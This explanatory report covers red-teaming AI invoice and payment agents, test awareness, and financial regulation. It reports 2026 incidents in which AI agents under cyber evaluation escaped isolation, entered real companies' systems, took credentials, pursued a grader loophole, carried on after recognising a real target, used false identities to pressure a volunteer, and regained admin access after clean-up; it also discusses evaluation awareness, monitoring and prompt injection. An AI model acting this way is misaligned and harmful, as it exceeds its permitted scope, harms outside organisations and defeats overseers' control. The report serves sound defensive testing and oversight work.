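The company can calculate how much test awareness could distort the results in the worst case. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and never pays a doctored invoice when it does. If criminals would succeed 2% of the time against the live agent, the red team will succeed only 0.2% of the time. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 1% upper bound applies to the red team's success rate, and the bound for criminals is ten times higher, at 10%. Sending more invoices would lower both bounds but not the tenfold difference between them. Heidari and colleagues report that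 an outside evaluator declined to assess how well aligned one leading model was because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested.

A more believable test should narrow the gap. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. The red team should therefore invoice for something the company would buy, as well as copying a real supplier's logo. It could also mix 100 test invoices with 100 real ones and ask the model, in a separate session, which are tests. Li and colleagues reason that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

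The company can also rely on controls that work whether or not the agent recognises that it is being tested, such as the record system's block on changes to bank details.

### A model the company can't open or freeze

A company that rents a model usually can't inspect it, and can't keep using the same version after the provider retires it. It also needs the provider's permission before it attacks the hosted service. The red team can test how the agent responds to an invoice and still not learn what filters the provider applies, what the provider records or when the filters will change.

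The provider's own test reports may leave out what a customer needs to know. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three, and followed no common standard for what to disclose. Some findings were too sensitive to publish, but a customer reading such a report still can't tell which weaknesses remain. The exercises are now old, and providers may have become more open since.

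The invoice company can at least check for unannounced changes by running the same 200 old invoices through the agent every morning, although this won't reveal a backdoor. Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of them wrong, and the company investigates if the agent makes ten or more errors. If the errors are independent, there will be a false alarm about once in 130 days. If the error rate rises to 6%, the check will raise an alarm on about 77% of days.

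The company can also negotiate for notice before a model changes, access to logs after an incident, and a named person from the provider who takes part in its tabletop exercises. A small customer may have little bargaining power, but it could instead run an open-weight model on its own servers, where it could freeze the version and attack it freely. However, small open-weight models can be much easier to fool, as the tests with synthetic compliance documents showed, so the company might trust this agent less despite understanding it better.

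### Many companies, one model

An exercise run by one company doesn't show whether its bank could respond if many companies were attacked at once. Suppose 25 companies use the same bank and run their invoice agents on the same model, and a criminal finds wording that gets all the agents to make fraudulent payments. Each company has rehearsed a call to the bank's fraud team and expects an answer within ten minutes. If each has 200 payments to recall, the bank will receive 5,000 requests at about the same time, and companies that passed their own exercises could still fail to get through.

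Agents can also do damage by all making the same cautious decision. If a false news story reports that a supplier is insolvent, all 40 agents may hold payments to it until somebody checks the story. The supplier could cope with one late payment, but 40 late payments at once might make it insolvent.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that advances in AI are connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. The committee that oversees the UK financial system made this judgement, and it also considered the system resilient so far despite these risks.

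One company can include part of the problem in its own exercise. The facilitator could announce that the model provider's other customers have the same fault and that the bank's fraud team has a six-hour queue, so the players would have to decide what to do without the bank. The company could also keep a second model from another provider, which would help if the first had an outage. It would help less against a skilled attacker, because attacks that beat a strong model often work on others too, as Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed. Companies would have to test together to find out whether many of their recovery plans depend on the same people, and somebody with influence over all of them would have to organise it.

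### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting AI red teaming as a cure for every possible risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They also argued that public discussion of red teaming did more to reassure regulators than to solve a particular problem, but accepted that companies may use it effectively in private.

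The six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined give some support to the charge of theatre. Many of the exercises had vague goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Testers with limited time often returned to subjects where they could easily get a bad answer, so they may not have tried more difficult attacks. The researchers found the cases through news stories and public reports, and acknowledge that companies may do other testing that they don't disclose. Interviews by Ren and colleagues provide some evidence from inside organisations. One tester described something close to literal theatre, in which the boss wanted the defenders to win.

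EchoLeak is good evidence that attacking real products is useful, because Microsoft fixed the flaw with no known victims. It is weaker evidence for a company's own exercises, since the researchers who found the flaw worked for another company. A repair proves only that somebody acted on the finding, so the red team still has to test the repair with new attacks.

An exercise is much less likely to be theatre if a bad result can change a decision. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers, including what level of risk is acceptable, who is responsible for repairs and how to tell whether the repairs worked. The invoice company should answer these before the test. If the directors can't name a result that would make them delay the launch, the test probably won't affect their decision.

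It is harder to establish whether exercises reduce the number or size of AI incidents. Ren and colleagues interviewed testers, and Feffer and colleagues compared accounts of exercises, so neither study could measure an effect on incidents. A direct test would need many companies. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious AI incident each year, and regular exercises halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 900 companies that run exercises and 900 that don't.

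Researchers would also have to assign companies to the two groups at random, because companies that choose to run exercises may already have better security. Even then, the companies that run exercises might report more incidents at first because their staff have learned to notice them.

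## Can a test cause harm outside the test?

During 2026, AI agents under test broke into real companies' systems, took login details and tried to deceive real people. Most of these tests measured how well a model could hack. AI developers and specialist evaluators ran the tests, often with safeguards reduced or switched off. The incidents show which precautions failed, but not how often a business's routine test of its own invoice agent would go wrong, because none of them happened in that kind of test.

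### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July, agents in an internal evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its products. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

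On 8 July, the agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the evidence on that comes mainly from OpenAI.

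Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity inside its own network, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's technical report describes earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw some unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity took down an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them,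 and the dates OpenAI gives support that reading.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most already had the right code, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's grader didn't do. Impossible tasks also seem to have contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

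OpenAI has since tightened its network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the monitoring would catch a different incident.

### Three developers and one testing firm

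OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest from April, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for several AI developers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

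In the worst case, which covered four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

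Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Here the models mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse, whereas testers usually worry that an agent will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. Only the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they can't establish that newer models behave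 better.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security hole in another company's service. Google's case dates from May. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Gemini entered three companies' systems after an exercise in which the simulated target again shared its name with a real company. Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July. Google informed the companies and the US authorities but initially chose not to tell the public, on the grounds that Gemini had done no damage. It confirmed the incidents in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

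Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty has invited researchers to test its systems.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying this "wasn't a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. That distinction is fair, but the models still entered other companies' systems. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are less independent than they look, since all three involved internet access that should have been closed at Irregular. They are better evidence that one contractor's mistake can affect several clients than that three developers' models share a tendency to attack outsiders. The Hugging Face breach came from OpenAI's internal tests, so Irregular's mistake doesn't explain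 it.

### When the testers left the internet on

The UK's AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber evaluation with seven models. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

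That leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and later agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

In the most serious case, an agent created false identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the people the agents had contacted. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet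 access in its tests and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

After OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that these did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make the problem harder to dismiss, but nobody knows how many similar tests ran without incident or how many incidents remain undisclosed.

The evidence is weaker for the Indian case that Prastik Gyawali described in the Nepali Times, because his account of CERT-In's disclosure is second-hand, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI examined their own logs. The case is a reason for a company to check its own logs, but it should count for little in an estimate of the risk.

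### What carries over to an invoice agent

The invoice company has no reason to switch off its agent's safeguards or give the agent a hacking task. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's ordinary products. The invoice company should worry more about connections between its test copy and its live business.

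The live agent's settings include the real key to the bank. If an engineer had duplicated those settings to create the copy, the £216,000 that the agent paid out in the red team's first test would have left the company's account. Some of the money might have gone to strangers if the team had made up the account numbers. The test should therefore use dummy accounts that the company owns and new keys that work only on the fake bank.

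The Anthropic and Google cases show that invented names need checking too. The company can look up each fictional supplier in the company register and check that nobody owns a matching web domain. For email, it can use addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

Test material can enter live work through shared infrastructure. If ten of the doctored invoices stay in a folder that the live agent also reads, the company can expect to lose about £21,600 at the first test's 36% success rate. Test invoices could also enter the agent's memory or the next set of training examples, and the company would then have poisoned its own model. Knight Capital lost money in a similar way because of leftover test data, though no AI was involved.

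Every task in a test also needs a permitted way for the agent to end it. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some of its agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. If a test invoice has no matching purchase order, the agent should be able to refer it to a person. Otherwise, the testers may be rewarding the agent for getting round the rules.

### Blocking and watching

The permission document for a live attack lists the systems that the red team may touch, and the agent's instructions need to set the same limits. Anthropic's instructions placed no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden code, and the company thinks that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But an agent can ignore an instruction, so the network and the payment system also have to enforce the limits.

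Someone then has to test the block before each exercise. An engineer can work from the same place as the agent and try to open a website, email a colleague's private address and pay one penny to a company account. Each attempt should fail and raise an alert. The engineer should also list every service that the copy shares with the live network and check whether any of those services can reach the outside, because OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and got out through a shared service. If an outside firm runs the test, the contract should name who makes these checks. Anthropic concedes that carefully checking all internet routes before its tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

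Even a well-tested block can fail, so somebody has to watch the test as it runs. In the 2026 cases, the testers found out long after the agents had reached outsiders.

| Test | Activity against outsiders began | Testers found out | What alerted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network, then Hugging Face's evidence |
| Anthropic | April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
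| Google | May | Late July | A message from Irregular |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | A general security alert |

Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would probably not have been enough. Only six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs reached real organisations, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. An automatic alarm on outgoing connections can cover every run. The invoice company could set its alarm to go off whenever the copy tries to contact an address or account that isn't on the test list.

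### Stopping the test and cleaning up

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. The responders at OpenAI let the run continue on 27 June. Under the company's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

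Thirty minutes is too long to wait before stopping some tests. An invoice agent handles about 250 invoices in that time, so if any part of the test involves live payments, the system should stop first and people should investigate afterwards. The person in charge needs a working off switch and a deputy, and must not be penalized for halting a test that turns out to be harmless.

Before the test, the company should get the bank's and the model provider's agreement and list the outsiders to call if the test has effects outside the test environment. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations.

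Clean-up after a test can miss working keys and models that are still running. Before OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, agents running a different model found keys left over from earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had also reported that the family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but it found one more version still running on 29 July. Responders should save the logs first, then cancel every key used in the test, even those they think nobody copied.

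The invoice company can keep a private list of its test invoice numbers and search for them after the test in the live mailbox, payment queue, agent memory and training data. Stamping "TEST" on each invoice would make the search easier, but it would also reveal the test to the agent.

### How banks control a live attack

Some banks already undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers attack a bank's production systems under agreed rules, using intelligence about real attackers. The staff who defend the systems don't know about the test, but a small control team inside the bank assesses the risks beforehand, agrees the scope, follows the testers' progress and can suspend the attack.

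The control team can also tell the test from a real crime. If the bank's defenders report an intruder, the team can ask the testers whether they are responsible. OpenAI had nobody linking the breach to its own agents on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face about a breach those agents had caused. The invoice company could give this job to two people, such as the finance director and an engineer who isn't on the red team. They would keep the list of tests, receive every alarm and check any report of strange payments against the list.

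But the arrangement relies on the testers being people. A human tester who strays into a stranger's network will normally stop and phone the control team, and may face prosecution for carrying on. An agent may not recognise that it has strayed, or may continue anyway, as Opus 4.7 did. There may also be too many agents for a small team to supervise by phone. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands. The control team therefore needs automatic limits when an AI agent plays the attacker.

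### Safer tests are less realistic

Every connection the company removes makes the test safer but less realistic. An agent without internet access can't follow malicious instructions on a web page, so the test would miss that attack. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

A company can recover some realism in an isolated test by saving copies of the web pages its agent normally visits and planting the red team's text in them. The agent can read these pages but can't contact anyone. However, it also can't follow links to pages the testers didn't save, and it may detect that those pages are missing.

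The company should run live tests only for questions that a copy of the system can't answer. It can use the copy to test whether hidden text can fool the agent. To learn whether a busy clerk would report a suspicious call, it has to run the test in the real office on an ordinary day, but the agent doesn't need to move any money.

If the company also wants to test the real connection to its bank, it can connect the agent to a separate account holding £500, with no overdraft. If the agent tries to pay a £6,000 invoice, the bank will refuse for lack of funds. The red team can count these attempts, and the company can't lose more than £500. However, the company won't learn whether the bank's fraud checks would have caught the payment.

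## What do regulators require, and does AI need its own stress tests?

No financial regulator requires the invoice company to test its agent, because the company isn't a financial firm. A bank that used the same agent to pay its customers' bills would face more rules. It might have to let testers attack its live systems in the EU, or take part in a stress test in the UK, in which the authorities set a severe scenario and firms work out how they would cope. Most of the rules and exercises that could apply to the bank either don't mention AI or focus on criminals who use it.

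| Measure | Who has to take part? | Attacks on a firm's own AI | Attacks that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-led tests under DORA, an EU law | Financial firms that an authority selects | Only if the testers take that route | Only if the testers imitate attackers who use AI |
| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Developers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | Yes | Only if the target is the AI system |
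| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Nobody | Within its subject | Not its main subject |
| US supervisors' questions about agents | Banks, but with no set test so far | Partly, through questions about limits and shut-down | Partly, through questions about cyber defence |
| CBEST, a UK scheme of live attacks | Firms that the authorities choose | Only if the testers take that route | Yes, under the planned changes |
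| UK stress test planned for 2027 | Firms that the authorities choose | Unclear | Yes |
| G7 tabletop exercises | Finance authorities, possibly joined by firms | Not a stated aim | Yes |

### What EU law requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. They can choose from several methods, including penetration tests and scenario-based tests.

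Article 26 adds threat-led penetration tests for firms that the authorities select, mainly because the financial system depends on them. A selected firm must undergo a test at least every three years, although its authority can change the interval. The testers attack the live systems behind several or all of the firm's critical functions, and the authority approves the scope. Under detailed rules adopted in 2025, the active attack must last at least 12 weeks. Attackers and defenders then review the test together, and the firm must plan how to fix the weaknesses found.

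Article 26 doesn't mention AI. The bank's payment agent would be in scope because it supports a critical function, and a model rented from a supplier could be in scope for the same reason. But the testers don't have to attack everything in scope. A red team with 12 weeks to move €1 million will look for the easiest route, perhaps a stolen administrator's password, and may never send the agent a doctored invoice. If the bank wants to learn how the agent handles an attack, the agreed goals should include misleading it.

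Even then, the test would be a poor measure of how often the agent can be fooled, because a red team trying to stay hidden can't send hundreds of hostile documents. If it sends five, and each has a 36% chance of working, as the doctored invoices did before the company's repair, the chance that at least one works is about 89%. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to about 5%, so the red team would very likely miss a weakness that a more patient criminal could exploit. The interval between tests is also long for AI, since MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI would go through about 36 monthly editions in that time.

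DORA allows several firms to test a shared supplier together when separate tests could harm the supplier's other customers. This could suit a model that many banks rent, since one group of testers could spend far more time on it than each bank could alone. About a fifth of the major incidents at banks between January 2025 and September 2026 originated with suppliers, according to DORA data in Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB). That figure covers incidents of every kind, so it doesn't show how many involved AI. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study, says the study also treats a firm's own AI as a possible target, through prompt injection or an agent with too much access.

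Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their use. It explicitly covers attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered model components or inputs crafted to cause mistakes, as well as attacks on confidentiality. It also covers ordinary errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to handle them.

Article 15 doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks. Under Article 9, developers have to test against measures and probability thresholds that they define beforehand. The developer of a loan-scoring model could decide that no more than 1% of adversarial applications may succeed, and would need about 300 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to support that figure with 95% confidence. A developer that chose 10% would need only 29. Both developers could claim to have met their thresholds, and whether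 10% is "appropriate" for a loan model is a matter of judgement.

The duty in Article 15 falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A bank that buys a loan-scoring model has other duties, such as following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the model and monitoring its operation. The list of high-risk uses extends well beyond finance and includes software that screens job applicants, so a developer of a recruitment tool would have to protect it against CVs with hidden instructions. But the list's entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection, and the list doesn't include paying suppliers. An invoice agent or a bank's fraud classifier can therefore lose a great deal of money without being "high-risk", because the law mainly covers harm to people's health, safety and rights.

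These duties were due to apply to lending and recruitment from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. A bank that buys a loan-scoring model before December 2027 should ask to see the developer's attack tests, because the developer may not yet be required to run any.

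### Guidance and questions without a set test

The US has a more detailed document but no equivalent duty. The voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, published in February 2026 with the Treasury's backing, adapts NIST's general guidance on AI risk for financial firms. Its 230 control objectives describe what a firm's controls should achieve. A bank that adopts an objective about hostile inputs would still need to decide how many attacks to run, who runs them and what result would delay a launch.

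US supervisors are asking about some of the same things. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from October, describes how the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators are questioning banks of all sizes. They ask what limits banks place on their agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace each decision and how they would shut an agent down. The account comes from unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment. By that account, they are still gathering information and haven't told banks what to do.

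A bank could answer all these questions from its documents without ever having used its kill switch. Regulators would learn more from a one-line answer on when the bank last used the switch in a test, and how long the final payment took to stop, than from a long description of the controls.

European supervisors have concentrated on recovery. In July, the ECB gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against cyber attacks that use AI, including better backups. Khaleej Times also quotes a source saying supervisors were asking eurozone banks to map where they use AI and make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The request resembles the kill-switch test described earlier, and it applies whether an attacker or the bank's own agent causes the problem. The source said some banks still had significant gaps.

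The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has come closest to asking for tests of firms' own AI. In October, it published examples of good and poor practice drawn from firms' testing during 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA says firms should stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how far they depend on a single model. The examples of poor practice include releasing automated services to customers without enough testing. The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. If they do, regulators could compare what goes wrong in tests with what goes wrong in use, which would help show whether the tests work.

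However, the instruction to "stress-test" is vague. A firm could give its agent twice the usual number of invoices and call that a stress test, even if none of the invoices were malicious.

### The UK argument

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing". It also accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Deputy governor Breeden, replying for the Bank on 1 April, rejected that description but agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI.

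The Committee's recommendation, which Breeden's letter quotes, was about preparing firms for "AI-driven market shocks". Such a shock could happen without anyone compromising an AI system. Suppose trading agents at 30 firms read the same bad news and all sell the same bonds within a minute. Each agent follows its instructions, but together they push the price down, which may set off more selling. A red team attacking one firm's agent wouldn't discover this, because the danger comes from how the agents react to one another.

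Breeden did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test. The Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, and planned to use the results in its wider stress tests. It was also working with other countries' authorities on simulations of trading agents that behave alike, and adding AI scenarios to existing tests for cyber attacks and other disruption to services. The Bank and the Committee therefore agreed that the authorities should test for AI risks, and differed mainly over whether AI needs a separate test.

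The Committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Financial regulators could then oversee them directly and require them to test how they would handle severe disruption. The Treasury had designated none by April. Designation would help banks that rent their models and have little bargaining power.

Over the following months, the authorities said much more about attackers who use AI than about attacks on firms' own systems. In May, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* urged firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks. It covers management, security holes, suppliers, protection and recovery, but a footnote says it isn't meant to introduce new expectations. By July, the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme that firms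 can run with less involvement from supervisors. According to UK Finance, the Bank wanted to emphasise attacks that disrupt many firms at once and leave them less time to respond.

In September, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that the hacking incidents at AI developers reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that regulation "is not, in my view, the right place to start". He put understanding, testing and credible points of intervention first, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In November, he called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new models before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers' *Bank of England sees growing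 financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Such tests would cover the models but not the processes that banks build around them.

The Bank's plans became more definite in November. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes three changes:

- The Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test in 2027 will include a scenario involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It will look at how firms and the wider sector respond, how they restore services and what the disruption means for financial stability.
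- The Bank is updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.
- In December 2026, the financial authorities were due to rehearse how they would coordinate their response to several incidents involving frontier AI at the same time.

The December exercise had not yet taken place when Business Quarter reported on it on 28 November, so its results can't yet count as evidence for either side. The 2027 scenario may include a bank's own AI, because "AI-related operational disruption" could describe an agent that pays the wrong accounts or a criminal who uses AI to shut down a payment system. The planned changes to CBEST, however, are clearly about attackers.

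The Bank may also run a test closer to what the Committee asked for. It is considering AI, among other subjects, for its next system-wide exploratory scenario, in which banks, insurers and investment funds work through the same crisis and the Bank studies how their reactions affect one another. This format could capture the 30 agents selling the same bonds. But the Bank had not decided by late October and could still choose another subject, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

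Other countries have chosen a similar approach to the Bank's. In October, finance ministers and central bank governors from the G7 group of large economies agreed to hold tabletop exercises on cyber attacks that use AI. A Japanese official told reporters that the authorities will test their existing procedures and then revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express. Private firms may join some of the exercises. If an attack hit banks in several countries, the authorities would need to share information quickly, and they can practise this in a tabletop exercise.

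### Separate tests, or AI in the existing ones?

The best argument for a separate AI test is that existing tests can be completed without testing AI. Testers under DORA or CBEST can break in through an ordinary security flaw, and a stress test about a long outage can end with every firm restoring its systems from clean copies. UK supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, which uses systems independent of the bank's main ones. This would be valuable if an attacker had destroyed or corrupted the main systems, but a clean copy of an agent can still obey instructions hidden in a customer's document.

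Testing AI also takes many attacks and frequent retests. An exercise that takes a year to plan can't keep up with a model that changes every few months. Perhaps few conventional testers know how to write a good prompt injection, and a red team judged on whether it breaks into the bank has little reason to learn.

On the other hand, customers don't care whether AI caused the problem, and the bank has to find and correct their misdirected payments either way. The UK's impact tolerance rules already apply whatever the cause, and they cover wrong data as well as outages. Breeden describes the existing rules as flexible and focused on outcomes. A rule written around today's AI agents could become outdated within a couple of years, while a limit on how much money may go to the wrong accounts would still make sense.

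A separate AI test could also repeat the mistake of testing the model but not the process around it. In the tabletop scenario, the criminal first broke into a supplier's mailbox, which is an ordinary cyber attack, and then used it to mislead the agent. A team that tests only AI might start with the doctored invoice and never check how easily someone could get into the mailbox, while a conventional team might take over the mailbox and not test what an attacker could do with it. Putting both kinds of tester in the same exercise would let them test the whole attack.

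Only about 2% of respondents to the 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA had given agents broad autonomy, so a compulsory test of autonomous payment agents would currently have little to examine at most of them. This objection may soon weaken, because firms can expand an agent's permissions in an afternoon, while the authorities may take more than a year to prepare an exercise.

A new exercise doesn't seem necessary for rehearsing the response to a compromised AI system, because the authorities could include such a system in the scenario for the 2027 stress test. For example, they could tell a bank that, for the past five working days, its AI agent has handled 200,000 payments a day and sent 0.5% of them to the wrong accounts. The bank would have to explain how it would find the 5,000 misdirected payments among a million, how many it could correct in a day and what its customers would do in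 the meantime. It could do this without giving a hostile document to a real agent.

Banks do need separate tests to find out whether an agent can be fooled, and these should run much more often than stress tests. Banks could run them themselves and share the results with their supervisors, including the number of attacks, the success rate and when the results expire. Supervisors could then choose more realistic stress-test scenarios. If tests at ten banks showed that attackers could usually change account numbers but rarely get a large payment released, a scenario with many small payments would be more useful than one with a single large theft.

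The Committee's market shock is harder to fit into either arrangement. A bank's own tests can't reveal how other firms' trading agents would react, and a test of recovery from a cyber attack starts too late, after something has broken. The case for a separate, system-wide exercise is strongest here. The simulations Breeden mentioned could help the Bank design one, provided the simulated agents resemble those that firms actually use.

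### How many firms test their AI this way?

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth AI survey with the FCA, 86% of the 196 firms that responded said they used AI, up from 75% in 2024. But the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, and only 105 firms completed the full survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) therefore cautions that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector.

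About 80% of the firms that completed the full survey, or roughly 84, had deployed AI agents. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Most agents made recommendations and left decisions to people, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments.

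The survey's headline findings don't include the share of firms that attack their own AI systems or rehearse their response to a compromise. The closest figures concern suppliers. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report. Lewis Silkin adds that many firms considered their cloud services both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving a provider.

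These figures don't prove that firms skip adversarial tests. A firm could rely on its supplier's assurances about the model and still test the finished agent with doctored documents. But a firm that hasn't tried switching providers has at best an untested fallback if its current one fails.

In another widely reported finding, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. This measures how worried firms are about attackers, not whether they have tested anything. The FCA also reviewed how firms use, test and prepare for frontier models with cyber capabilities. The review, published in September, introduced no new rules, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. Much of the accompanying material is about using AI to find weaknesses in a firm's own defences. A bank could be very good at that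 and still have an AI agent that obeys instructions planted by an attacker.

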